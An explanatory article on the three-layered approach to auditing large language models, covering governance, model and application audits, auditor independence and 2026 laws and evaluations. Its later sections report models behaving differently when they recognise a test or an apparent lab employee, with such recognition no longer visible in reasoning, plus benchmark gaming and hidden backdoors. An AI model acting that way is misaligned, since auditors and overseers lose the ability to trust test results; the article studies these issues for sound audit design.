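# The three-layered approach to auditing large language models (Mökander, Schuett, Kirk and Floridi, 2023)

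## What the proposal is and which audit practices it borrows

The three-layered approach is a plan for auditing large language models, AI systems that learn from huge bodies of text and then produce writing or code in reply to a prompt. Jakob Mökander, Jonas Schuett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Luciano Floridi proposed it in *Auditing Large Language Models* (2023). Under the plan, independent auditors would examine the company that builds a model, the model itself before release, and the products that other firms build on it. The four authors worked at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, among other places. They posted a preprint in February 2023, published the article in the journal *AI and Ethics* on 30 May, and posted a revised preprint in June.

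Mökander et al. define an audit as a systematic, independent process of gathering and judging evidence about an entity and reporting the result to those concerned. The proposal relies on this definition covering organisations as well as software. A *governance audit* examines the organisation, procedures, incentives and risk management of the provider, the company that trains a language model and releases it or sells access to it. A *model audit* examines the model's capabilities and limitations before release, independently of any particular use. An *application audit* examines a product that a downstream developer has built on a provider's model. Each audit's findings inform the others.

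### One model, many products

Earlier AI audits mostly dealt with systems that had one job, such as screening job applicants, ranking search results or helping with a medical diagnosis. The auditor could check whether the system did that job lawfully and well. With language models, a provider first pre-trains a general model on text from the internet, and downstream developers then adapt it, often with far less data, to translate, write code or diagnose illness. Researchers call a model that can be adapted in this way a foundation model.

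An auditor who examines a hiring tool that runs on such a model can test whether the tool treats applicants unequally, but she can't see how the provider collected its training text, what it knew about the model's weaknesses, or whether anybody there was responsible for acting on them. Many other products may have the same weaknesses. If she starts by auditing the provider instead, she may not be able to test the hiring tool because it may not exist yet.

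In the February preprint, the authors attribute the difficulty of auditing large language models to four properties. The models serve a wide range of uses, so auditors have no single purpose to check or set of effects to measure. They gain new abilities as they get larger, and tests before release may miss these. They learn regularities of language without needing a model of the real world, so auditors have trouble interpreting the models without the training data. Outsiders often have access to them only through a programming interface, if at all.

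For the harms that audits should catch, the authors took over a list from Weidinger and colleagues, who in *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021) sorted more than 20 risks into six areas:

- Discrimination: a model perpetuates stereotypes and biases, which can affect how people see a group and what its members receive.
- Information hazards: it leaks private information, or infers it.
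- Misinformation hazards: misleading output leaves people less well informed and wears down trust in shared information.
- Malicious use: somebody uses it for personalised scams or large-scale fraud.
- Human–computer interaction harms: people overestimate a system that seems human and use it in unsafe ways.
- Automation and environmental harms: the system takes over paid work, and training and running it consume a lot of computing power.

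The basic reason for having more than one layer is that these harms arise at different points in the chain. A leak of personal data results from what the provider put into the training set and how it trained the model. Whether a difference in treatment counts as unjust discrimination depends on how the model is used and on the country's law.

### Three borrowed traditions

Mökander et al. acknowledge that few of the techniques in their proposal are new. The proposal combines three kinds of checking that already existed.

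Mökander and colleagues model the governance audit on the work of IT auditors, who assess whether a firm's software development and quality management are adequate and have full access to internal reports on how the firm operates. The model audit takes its methods from computer science, where researchers use testing and verification to examine the properties of a computational model directly. The application audit draws on product certification, in which testers check consumer goods for legal compliance and technical safety before sale. This match is less close, because certification needs a fixed standard, which language-model products mostly lacked in 2023, and because Mökander and colleagues want application audits to continue after launch. They also warn that auditing a product is not the same as certifying it.

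Mökander's survey of the field, *Auditing of AI* (2023), traces AI auditing to a different set of origins: financial accounting, safety engineering and social-science field experiments. Safety auditing gives the best support for examining the company as well as the software. Most accidents with engineered systems, he reports, come from flawed requirements or handling mistakes, and relatively few from broken components. But safety audits can also turn into box-ticking, which wastes money and can leave people feeling safer than they are.

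### What the auditor gets to see

An IT auditor needs the company's files, a model tester needs the model, and a product tester often needs only the product. Mökander et al. therefore set an access requirement for each layer, using a typology that Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven published in 2022. At the lowest level of access, auditors have only public information about how a system was developed. At the middle level, they have the model and can change its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and review the objectives it was trained on. At the highest level, they have everything the developer has, including the training data, the organisation's processes and the reasons for building the system.

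Governance audits need the highest level of access, and model audits need the middle level. For application audits, Mökander et al. think it is enough for auditors to send inputs, see the outputs, and use public documents to check legal compliance.

They call the top level "white-box", but the term's meaning varies between papers. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) later divided the typology into seven levels, with "white-box" at the top for complete knowledge of the model and its data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, uses the term even more narrowly.

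| Work | What "white-box" covers | Training data | Staff and internal procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mökander and colleagues | How and why the provider developed the model | Yes | Yes |
| Koshiyama and colleagues | Architecture, learning procedure, objectives, parameters | Yes | Not in the definition |
| *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | Weights, training procedure, source code | Typically not | Not in the definition |

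Naming what the auditor receives is safer. *Full access* covers the model and the organisation's staff, documents and data. *Model access* covers the parameters and training procedure but not the organisation. *Black-box access* means the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs.

The seven-level version also gives a practical reason to doubt the 2023 scheme. Koshiyama and colleagues think complete access best suits internal auditors or in-house consultants, because anyone else would need agreements on confidentiality, data sharing and intellectual property. Mökander and colleagues accept that such agreements add to the burden, but still want outside auditors to have full access. Laws have required less access. On Koshiyama and colleagues' reading, the EU's Digital Services Act only requires online platforms to let auditors see their processes, which is the lowest of the seven levels.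 New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, requires the fourth level, at which auditors can compare a system's predictions with real outcomes.

### The seven claims

Mökander et al. base the design on seven claims about how language models must be audited. They derived these claims by comparing what existing audits can do with the problems the models pose. Each claim starts from a distinction in the older auditing literature and determines part of the design.

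A *compliance audit* compares an entity with a fixed standard, while a *risk audit* is an open-ended search for what could go wrong. According to Mökander, financial auditors mainly checked compliance until the 1980s, when they began to look for business risks as well. Claim 1 is that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance for language models. No settled standards for these models existed in 2023, and rules written for one sector don't fit a model used in every sector. The governance and model layers therefore include risk audits, while strict compliance checks belong mostly to the application layer, where specific laws apply to a specific product.

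Claim 2 is that the auditors must be external. An internal audit team reports to the company's own board. It can see a great deal and produce findings early enough to change a design, but it may grow too close to the people it checks, and managers can ignore a finding that threatens the business. Mökander and colleagues think strong competition and fast-growing capabilities make these problems worse in AI, so in their proposal independent third parties carry out the audits on all three levels. Their argument shows that internal auditing isn't enough by itself, though they acknowledge it doesn't show that a provider can do without it.

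Outside auditors need access, so claim 3 is that the provider and auditor must actively work together. The February preprint had only six claims and lacked this one. In a *collaborative audit*, which the three-layered approach uses throughout, the audited company gives access and help. In an *adversarial audit*, outsiders test without privileged access, usually to expose a harm. Adversarial audits have roots in social-science experiments. In one, researchers answered job advertisements with similar made-up résumés, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with black-sounding names.

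This claim looks like the weakest of the seven. Mökander and colleagues themselves cite Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which found that commercial systems for classifying people's gender from photographs were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Outside testing and publicity led the companies to improve their systems quickly. Collaboration also weakens the independence that external auditors are supposed to have, since an auditor who helps to shape the next model will later have to judge the results of that advice. Mökander and colleagues concede that this worry is reasonable.

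Claim 4 is that an adequate auditing procedure needs both governance audits and technology audits. Technology auditors review a system's architecture, check whether the system meets its specification, or query it repeatedly to see how it behaves. These methods are poorly suited to finding out whether the provider sourced its training data responsibly, because that depends on the provider's conduct. Governance audits review a company's procedures, but they cannot foresee everything a system will do once people use it. The scheme therefore has one layer that examines processes and two that examine performance.

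Methods for auditing organisations carry over fairly well to AI companies, but methods for auditing technology need significant changes (claim 5). Past technology audits dealt with systems that had a well-defined job, such as reading radiology images or detecting corporate fraud, and a general model has no such job to test against. The three-layered approach therefore divides the technical work, assessing general characteristics at the model level and behaviour in context at the application level.

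Claim 6 is that model audits will play a key role, because a provider has limited information about what others will do with its model but can establish the model's limits and tell others about them. Older work distinguishes *functionality audits*, which examine what a system is for, from *impact audits*, which examine what its outputs do to people and the environment. A model audit falls between the two and examines how the system reaches its decisions. With rule-based AI, an auditor could do this by reading the source code. With a neural network, the auditor asks how its makers designed it, what data they used and how it scores on benchmarks. Mökander et al. regard this layer as their own addition to established practice, though its value depends on whether the tests measure what they are supposed to measure.

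The last distinction is between audits before and after deployment. Testing before deployment can prevent harm, but it can't anticipate everything, and most AI audits at the time assessed a system at a single point in time. Claim 7 is that a procedure must include continuous monitoring after release, which is done at the application layer. One reason Mökander et al. give is that some models keep learning. This reason is weaker than it sounds because, as they note, a model that its makers have "fixed" does not update itself when it receives new inputs. The better reason for monitoring is that real settings differ from test settings and keep changing.

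### How the authors arrived at three layers

Mökander et al. describe their method in an appendix. They searched five databases for work on auditing AI, then followed citations to find procedures from firms, governments and industry bodies, which gave them 126 documents. From these they drew up a typology of audits (for example, internal or external, before or after deployment) and treated every combination of its elements as a possible procedure. They then did the gap analysis that produced the claims, and looked for the smallest set of audits that would satisfy them, because they thought too much overlap would blur responsibility and waste scarce resources. Finally, they sought feedback on the draft in more than 20 interviews with researchers, professional auditors, policymakers and developers at leading AI companies. They acknowledge that this sequence is simplified and that the steps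 overlapped in practice.

The literature review and interviews support the reasoning behind the proposal. The review makes it less likely that Mökander et al. overlooked an established kind of audit, and the interviews gave practitioners a chance to object to anything unworkable. Neither can show whether three coordinated audits find more problems than one good audit would, or at what cost. Mökander et al. require that the benefits justify the costs, but in their summary they write only that the chosen audits "seem" to meet this condition.

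"Smallest set" is also less exact than it sounds. Mökander and colleagues considered a further layer, governance audits of downstream developers, but left it out because so many scattered firms build on these models that the audits would be hard to carry out. Others could judge the practicality differently. The chosen set also does not cover everything on the list it started from. Mökander and colleagues concede that it does not capture the loss of work to automation, which they think social and political reform should address.

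For his doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), Mökander spent 12 months following the drug company AstraZeneca, which funded his doctorate, as it prepared for and underwent an external audit of its AI ethics. That audit did not test the three-layered approach. The language-model proposal is a separate chapter of the thesis, based on the literature and the interviews. Mökander and his co-authors wrote that designing such procedures "is an art, not a science".

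### Why not audit only the applications?

A reader could accept all seven distinctions and still doubt the need for three layers. The objection is that harm reaches people through products, so auditors should examine the products and not the underlying model. This objection is serious because Mökander et al. themselves hold that discrimination and toxic language are best judged in context.

Mökander and colleagues answer that this is a false choice, since checks can be made at several stages of a supply chain. Some risks appear only in the product, while others, such as those from how training data is sourced, are easier to manage upstream. A provider can't control everything that happens to its model later, but it remains responsible for taking reasonable precautions against foreseeable risks at the stages it does control. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar,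 2024) extends the scheme to systems that also produce images, audio and video, and answers the objection in the same way.

The training-data example is the main support for this reply. An auditor with black-box access to a hiring tool can't inspect the text its model was trained on, so application audits can't be enough for risks that come from training data. But the reply supports governance audits more directly than model audits. A sceptic could accept that someone should inspect the provider and still ask why a model needs its own audit before anybody knows what it will be used for. The answer has to come from claim 6, that downstream developers need to learn a model's limits from somewhere, so it depends on how much they can learn from a test that isn't tied to a particular use.

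### What the proposal leaves out

Mökander and colleagues cover only procedure: what to audit, when, and by which criteria. They sketch some options for who should conduct the audits but do not choose among them, and they do not settle how to make sure that anyone acts on the findings. They say they left these questions open deliberately, because AI companies, policymakers and civil rights groups would have to negotiate the answers, and an early blueprint might start that discussion. Their 2024 chapter has the same limits. The omission is a large one because, under the 2023 scheme, an auditor may recommend changes after a governance audit, but the provider decides whether to make them, and the full report usually stays private.

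## Governance audits of the companies that build the models

Mökander and colleagues think governance audits should be mandatory for every company that designs and releases language models, and that application audits should be used more selectively. They argue that a company's procedures and incentives shape the technology it makes, and that efforts to reduce risk work best when senior executives support them. Providers already employ quality managers who know the company better than any outside auditor does. But confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits one's existing beliefs, can keep those managers from seeing a critical flaw.

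### The three tasks

Auditors need full access, so they and the model provider first have to sign non-disclosure and data-sharing agreements. Mökander and colleagues accept this burden partly because they want auditors to check the safeguards around high-risk projects that a provider may prefer not to discuss in public. An auditor who tests only released products might never learn that such a project exists.

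Mökander and colleagues set three tasks as a minimum, and a sector or country could add others. One is to review the company's governance structure, checking whether development follows best practice and whether the quality management system would catch risks specific to language models. For example, a company might have a sound process for fixing software bugs but none for deciding what to do when a model repeats personal data. They want auditors to keep accountability separate from blame at this stage, because the audit works best if the company's staff help to find the weaknesses.

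Another task is to create an audit trail, a dated record of how the model's capabilities developed. It covers the model's intended purpose, design choices, training data and tests. Much of this can go into documents that AI developers already write, such as model cards and datasheets, which are standard descriptions of models and datasets. People can later use the trail to compare the model with its specification, and the provider can use it to write the intended uses into its licences. Having to justify each choice in writing also forces staff to consider the trade-offs. However, an auditor who helps to compile the record is no longer fully independent when judging whether it is complete.

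The remaining task is to map roles and responsibilities, so that when something fails it is clear who should have prevented it. Companies quickly improved their gender classifiers after *Gender Shades*, and Mökander and colleagues take this as a sign that the fault lay in poor risk management rather than a hard limit of the technology. That reading is reasonable, but the quick repair shows only that the companies could fix the problem, not that mapping responsibilities would have led anyone to look for it.

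### Who reads the report

The full report goes to the provider's management and directors. Extracts may go to law enforcers, who can use them to check whether the provider meets legal duties such as having a risk management system, and to downstream developers, who can learn what the model is for, how the provider tested it and where it is weak.

Mökander and colleagues argue that governance audits improve accountability because publishing the results stops companies from covering up bad outcomes, but they also say that the reports usually stay private. Publishing extracts could recover some of the benefit, though a provider that chose the extracts itself could leave out the worst findings. Mökander and colleagues do not settle who should choose them.

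### Which risks this layer reaches

The scheme starts from six areas of harm, and governance audits deal directly with parts of two. The auditor can address malicious use by examining the provider's licences and its rules on who may use the model and how. To address leaks of personal data, the auditor can ask how the provider collected and filtered its training text, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the model.

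All of this is evidence about the provider's precautions. It could take all of them and still release a model that gives out a person's phone number, so someone also has to test the model. For discrimination, misinformation and excessive trust in human-like systems, Mökander and colleagues expect governance audits to help only indirectly, by making the model's purposes and limits better known, and leave the rest to model and application audits.

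### What happened at AstraZeneca

Some earlier evidence on auditing an organisation comes from the 12-month AstraZeneca study in *Operationalising AI Governance through Ethics-Based Auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022). Previous research on such audits had mostly concerned metrics and software tools, but AstraZeneca's main difficulties were the familiar ones of running a large company. It had to get decentralised units to agree on common standards, define the audit's scope, explain the changes to staff, and measure whether they made a difference.

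AstraZeneca was not a language model provider, so the study doesn't show whether auditors with full access to such a provider would find dangers that its own staff had missed. A large provider could well face the same obstacles, since it also has many teams and would need to settle the audit's scope. The difficulty of measuring outcomes matters most, because the three-layered approach is supposed to have benefits that justify its costs, and nobody can check that if a company can't tell what an audit changed.

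### Five kinds of auditor

The options that Mökander and colleagues sketch for who could carry out the audits number five, each with a precedent in another field.

| Kind of auditor | Precedent | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private firm | Accounting firms that audit company finances | The provider, which also chooses the auditor |
| Government agency | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves food and drug substances | Government, industry or both |
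| Industry body | The British Safety Council, which audits workplace health and safety | Member companies, through fees |
| Non-profit organisation | The Rainforest Alliance, which audits forestry | Public grants and donations |
| International organisation | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which audits nuclear medicine | Member countries |

Mökander et al. discuss trade-offs for only two of the five types of auditor. Private firms are under constant pressure to innovate, which helps in a fast-moving field, but they need good relations with the model providers to stay in business, which raises the risk of collusion. A government agency could make audits uniform and independent, but it could also slow releases and stifle innovation, and other countries might not accept its judgement.

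Mökander and colleagues maintain that their approach would work with any external auditor, but they also write that an auditing procedure "will only be as good as the institution delivering it". These views are hard to reconcile, because an auditor who hopes for the provider's business next year could complete all three tasks and still soften the report.

Mökander et al. recommend that like-minded providers set up and fund an independent industry body to conduct or commission the audits. Providers would then no longer choose their own auditors, though they would still pay for the audits.

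### Can an auditor be independent and collaborative?

It is practical for outside auditors to work with the provider because the provider has most of the expertise and resources needed to evaluate its models. But there is also a good deal of historical evidence against this arrangement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

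Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) expected similar trouble in the market for AI audits. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, they reviewed the audit provisions of the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, and asked who was likely to do the audits. They worried that traditional audit firms would standardise the work, and that ambitious methods from research would be lost to subcontracting and tight deadlines. On this view, an audit can fail even without collusion, because the firm does what it can repeat cheaply for many clients.

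Mökander and colleagues reply that doubts about independence arise no matter who conducts a collaborative audit. They note that other researchers have called for an "FDA for algorithms", and they leave the comparison of institutions to further research. They thereby concede most of the objection. In their 2024 restatement, they still count independence among the ideas that make auditing promising, but they now specify *operational* independence, which allows collaboration without requiring it. This is a weaker condition than financial independence. In the 2023 paper, they had described an industry body as operationally independent even though its member companies fund it.

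A better defence comes from penetration testing, in which a company invites specialists to break into its computer systems. Brundage and colleagues point out that the testers search for weaknesses as an attacker would and then help to repair them. So an auditor can cooperate with a company and still be suspicious of it. This answers the worry that cooperation makes auditors credulous, but it doesn't address concerns about money.

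Brundage and colleagues are stricter about money than the 2023 proposal. They say lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company, audit firms should avoid depending on any one client, and people should wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also say fees should not depend on the findings, but consider this insufficient because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. Because few auditors have all the necessary skills, they accept subcontracting, with a lead auditor who answers for the whole audit. Whether this would prevent the dilution that Terzis and colleagues feared depends on how much of the work the lead auditor can check.

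### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in January 2026, with authors from more than 20 organisations. It cites the layered approach among the work it builds on. It covers only companies that develop AI systems no more than about a year behind the state of the art, and leaves businesses that only use those systems to other kinds of audit.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should judge the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error. An auditor might find that a company's best-known product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that only its staff use. The company might change a filter or give a model a new tool after the test. Components that are safe separately might be unsafe together. The public service might be secure, but its safeguards hardly matter if thieves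 can access the model's parameters.

The auditors examine the models and systems, the computing hardware and the company's governance together. The 2023 list of tasks does not include the hardware, but records of its use can show whether a company has trained a large model without telling the auditors.

How much an audit can establish depends on time and access, so Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels. The costs are loose estimates.

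| Level | Duration | What auditors see of the organisation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Written statements, organisation chart, some internal information about the audited system | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | About $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, plus internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year |
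| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several separate teams, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Level 3 audits should catch most concealment, and level 4 audits should expose deliberate deception even by a company with great resources. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

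The 2023 demand for full access looks ambitious compared with these levels. Level 2 auditors see only parts of the training data, while Mökander and colleagues want access to all of it. This brings their governance audit closer to level 3, which Brundage and colleagues did not consider feasible in January 2026, though much of the difficulty comes from the continuous monitoring that level 3 also requires.

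From level 2 upwards, this design covers all three governance tasks. Auditors can use decision records and interviews to review the governance structure and find out who is responsible for what. Samples of training and testing logs form part of an audit trail.

### METR at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, came fairly close to this kind of audit in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on test results, computing power, staffing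 and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The access was still unusually deep, and Anthropic described it as "employee-like" in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026).

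The weak point was publication. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and say whether important findings depended on the missing material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But by METR's own account, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't examine it to see whether they would reach the same conclusion.

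Anthropic defends this kind of arrangement, in which evaluators study information privately and publish reasoned conclusions, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards from opaque judgements. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Accountants can keep a client's books private because they agree on how to read them, but evaluators of advanced AI have no such agreement yet. Cotra's argument is also an objection to the private report in the 2023 scheme.

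METR's record is more encouraging on independence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released with the November assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Evidently, an evaluator can work closely with a company and still contradict it. But METR is a non-profit that Anthropic did not pay, so its example is weak evidence of how a firm that depends on audit fees would behave.

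The November assessment comes closest to the audit trail, because METR used internal records to reconstruct how quickly capabilities had grown. The companion review checked whether the company's own assessment of one risk was sound, which is a small part of the governance task. Neither was meant to map responsibilities across Anthropic.

### What laws and pledges require

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. A frontier-model developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois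 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows it. A company that promises little will therefore find it easier to pass. Mökander and colleagues thought this sort of pure compliance audit was inadequate for language models. The audit is also narrower than the one they proposed, since it covers only mass casualties or property damage from weapons assistance, autonomous attacks or a model escaping its developer's control. That includes the gravest forms of malicious use but not an ordinary leak of personal data.

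Illinois thus requires part of the governance review. It also requires large developers to identify responsible contacts, as Cooley (2026) notes, but a list of contacts provides far less information than a map of who makes which decisions. Auditors may need development records to test compliance with a safety framework, but testing compliance is not the same as documenting a model's full development history.

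California and New York also regulate frontier developers, but Cooley points out that neither state's law requires independent audits. New York's legislature had passed such a requirement, but it was dropped in later negotiations, which industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Two California bills instead addressed the supply of auditors and standards. Under the 2025 text of SB 813, the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models against risk plans, which could include some review of governance. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state. It concerns auditors' conduct and assigns them none of the three tasks.

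At the federal level there is only a voluntary White House accord, which six companies signed in September 2026. They promised, among other things, to work with external auditors or evaluators. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that followed in December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

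A governance auditor would want to examine the internal team and the board committee, because they are part of the structure that decides how a company handles risk. But the promise to hire an auditor doesn't by itself guarantee that any of the three tasks will be done. In both Illinois and the White House accord, the company hires its own auditor, as in the private-firm arrangement where Mökander and colleagues saw a risk of collusion. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract before its auditor has examined anything.

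## Model audits before release

Model audits test the model itself, which governance audits do not. Mökander and colleagues would make both mandatory for every provider. Providers use model audit results to retrain the model and to write licences that rule out unsuitable uses. Downstream developers use them to learn the model's limits before they build on it.

### Testing a model that has no set job

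An auditor can assess a model independently of any particular use by inspecting its intrinsic features, such as whether its training data is complete and consistent. But training datasets are so large that reviewing them is expensive and technically difficult. Mökander and colleagues therefore expect more from an indirect approach, in which the auditor tests the model on many possible uses, links the results to general characteristics, and weights and combines them.

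The weight an auditor gives each test can matter as much as the tests themselves. Suppose a model scores 90 on medical questions and 50 on legal ones. An auditor who gives medicine 80% of the weight reports a score of 82, while one who gives law 80% reports 58. So the auditor still has to judge which uses matter most, even though the audit is supposed to be independent of any particular use.

Mökander and colleagues give three criteria for choosing which characteristics of a model to test. A characteristic should be ethically relevant, meaning it is directly linked to a known risk. It should be predictably transferable, meaning it affects the products people build on the model, and meaningfully operationalisable, meaning auditors have tools to measure it. Discrimination is clearly relevant, but it fails the last criterion at the model level because what counts as unjust depends on context.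 Transferability is the hardest to confirm because the auditor would have to examine how the model behaves in products that don't exist yet.

### Four characteristics and the tools of 2023

Mökander and colleagues offer four characteristics as examples and expect others to amend the list.

| Characteristic | What the auditor asks | Tool in 2023 | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well does the model do various tasks? | GLUE, which combines several language tasks into one score; BIG-bench, which includes tasks that seemed beyond the models of the time | Models quickly reached the level of non-expert humans on benchmarks like GLUE |
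| Robustness | How does it react to unexpected or hostile input? | AdvGLUE, which measures vulnerability to deliberate attacks | Robustness can also mean equal performance across groups of people |
| Information security | How hard is it to extract training data? | The exposure metric | It misses correct guesses about a user's private life |
| Truthfulness | How well does it tell the real world from merely possible ones? | TruthfulQA, with 817 questions in 38 domains | A good score may not carry over to a specialised field |

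Exposure measures how strongly a model has memorised a rare piece of its training text. A tester plants a random secret in that text, such as a nine-digit number, and trains the model. She then ranks every possible number from most to least probable according to the model. If there are N possible numbers and the planted one has rank r, its exposure is log₂ N − log₂ r. With a billion candidates, a planted number at the top of the ranking has an exposure of about 30, and one in the middle has an exposure of 1. Because the number is random, high exposure is good evidence that the model memorised it. The usual remedy, differential privacy, tends to make the model less accurate and slower to train.

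Auditors used these tools in 2023, but evaluators of the most advanced models now concentrate on dangerous abilities and on whether safeguards hold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of government testing in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through the document that Anthropic published with its November 2026 models. That document covers biological threats, cyber security and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read), and includes a METR report on the models' capabilities. Evaluators still test performance and robustness, but the performance tests now focus on how much damage a model could do rather than how useful it is.

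In their 2024 restatement, Mökander and colleagues keep performance, robustness and information security as examples but drop truthfulness, though they still mention it as hard to define in a way that works everywhere.

### What a truthfulness score shows

Truthfulness is a good test case for construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A model that scores 80% on TruthfulQA has answered about 654 of its 817 questions truthfully. Because the questions target popular misconceptions, the score is evidence that the model often avoids repeating them.

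A hospital can't tell from the score how the model will do on drug interactions. Mökander and colleagues also distinguish between how frequent a model's falsehoods are and how bad the worst ones are, and a percentage measures only frequency. For example, a model that is wrong about trivia 5% of the time may be safer than one that gets doses wrong 1% of the time.

Publishing the score as a standard would make it less informative. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If customers demanded a high TruthfulQA score, providers would have a reason to train on similar questions, and the score could rise while the model's answers about drugs stayed as bad as before. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a cruder possibility, in which a developer who knows the test changes the model's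 outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

Mökander and colleagues give a pragmatist reply. Philosophers disagree about whether truth is objective or depends on convention, but society can't wait for them to settle this. Courts decide what is true every day using workable definitions, and we should judge a theory by how well it works in practice. Mökander and colleagues accept that some problems of construct validity may never be solved, but maintain that some measures are better than others.

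The pragmatist argument is a good answer to the objection that auditors can't measure truthfulness until they know what truth is, but it helps less with TruthfulQA. A court rules on one claim after seeing the relevant evidence, whereas a benchmark has to represent everything a model might be asked. By the pragmatists' standard, a score is useful only if it predicts how products behave. Auditors therefore need new, private questions and checks against real use more urgently than they need a better definition of truth.

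### When the model recognises the test

Most model tests are also reliable only if a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. A model might behave better when its input looks like a test than it does with ordinary users, so the auditor's report might not describe the behaviour customers get.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. To look for cases where models did act on it, Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts of its automated tests with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. The forum user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the readouts connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the November 2026 models, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. According to cheema,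 Anthropic gives little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers don't know how to correct for it.

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an August 2026 study in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models answered apparent employees of AI labs more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, said that this is no longer visible in newer models. If so, an auditor who sees only text may have no way to notice that a model is adjusting its answers to the person asking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports, from testing before deployment, that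 several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### How much access does a model audit need?

Mökander and colleagues want model auditors to have access to both the model and its training data. In practice, auditors have usually had much less access. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues found that the publicly known voluntary audits of leading models had mostly relied on black-box access.

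They argue that black-box testing is inadequate. A model accepts so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that only a hidden trigger sets off. They also can't tell whether a harmless reply comes from the model or from a filter around it. An auditor with access to the parameters can calculate which small changes to an input will make a harmful output more likely, instead of trying inputs one by one. She can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show. With the developer's data and documentation, she can trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

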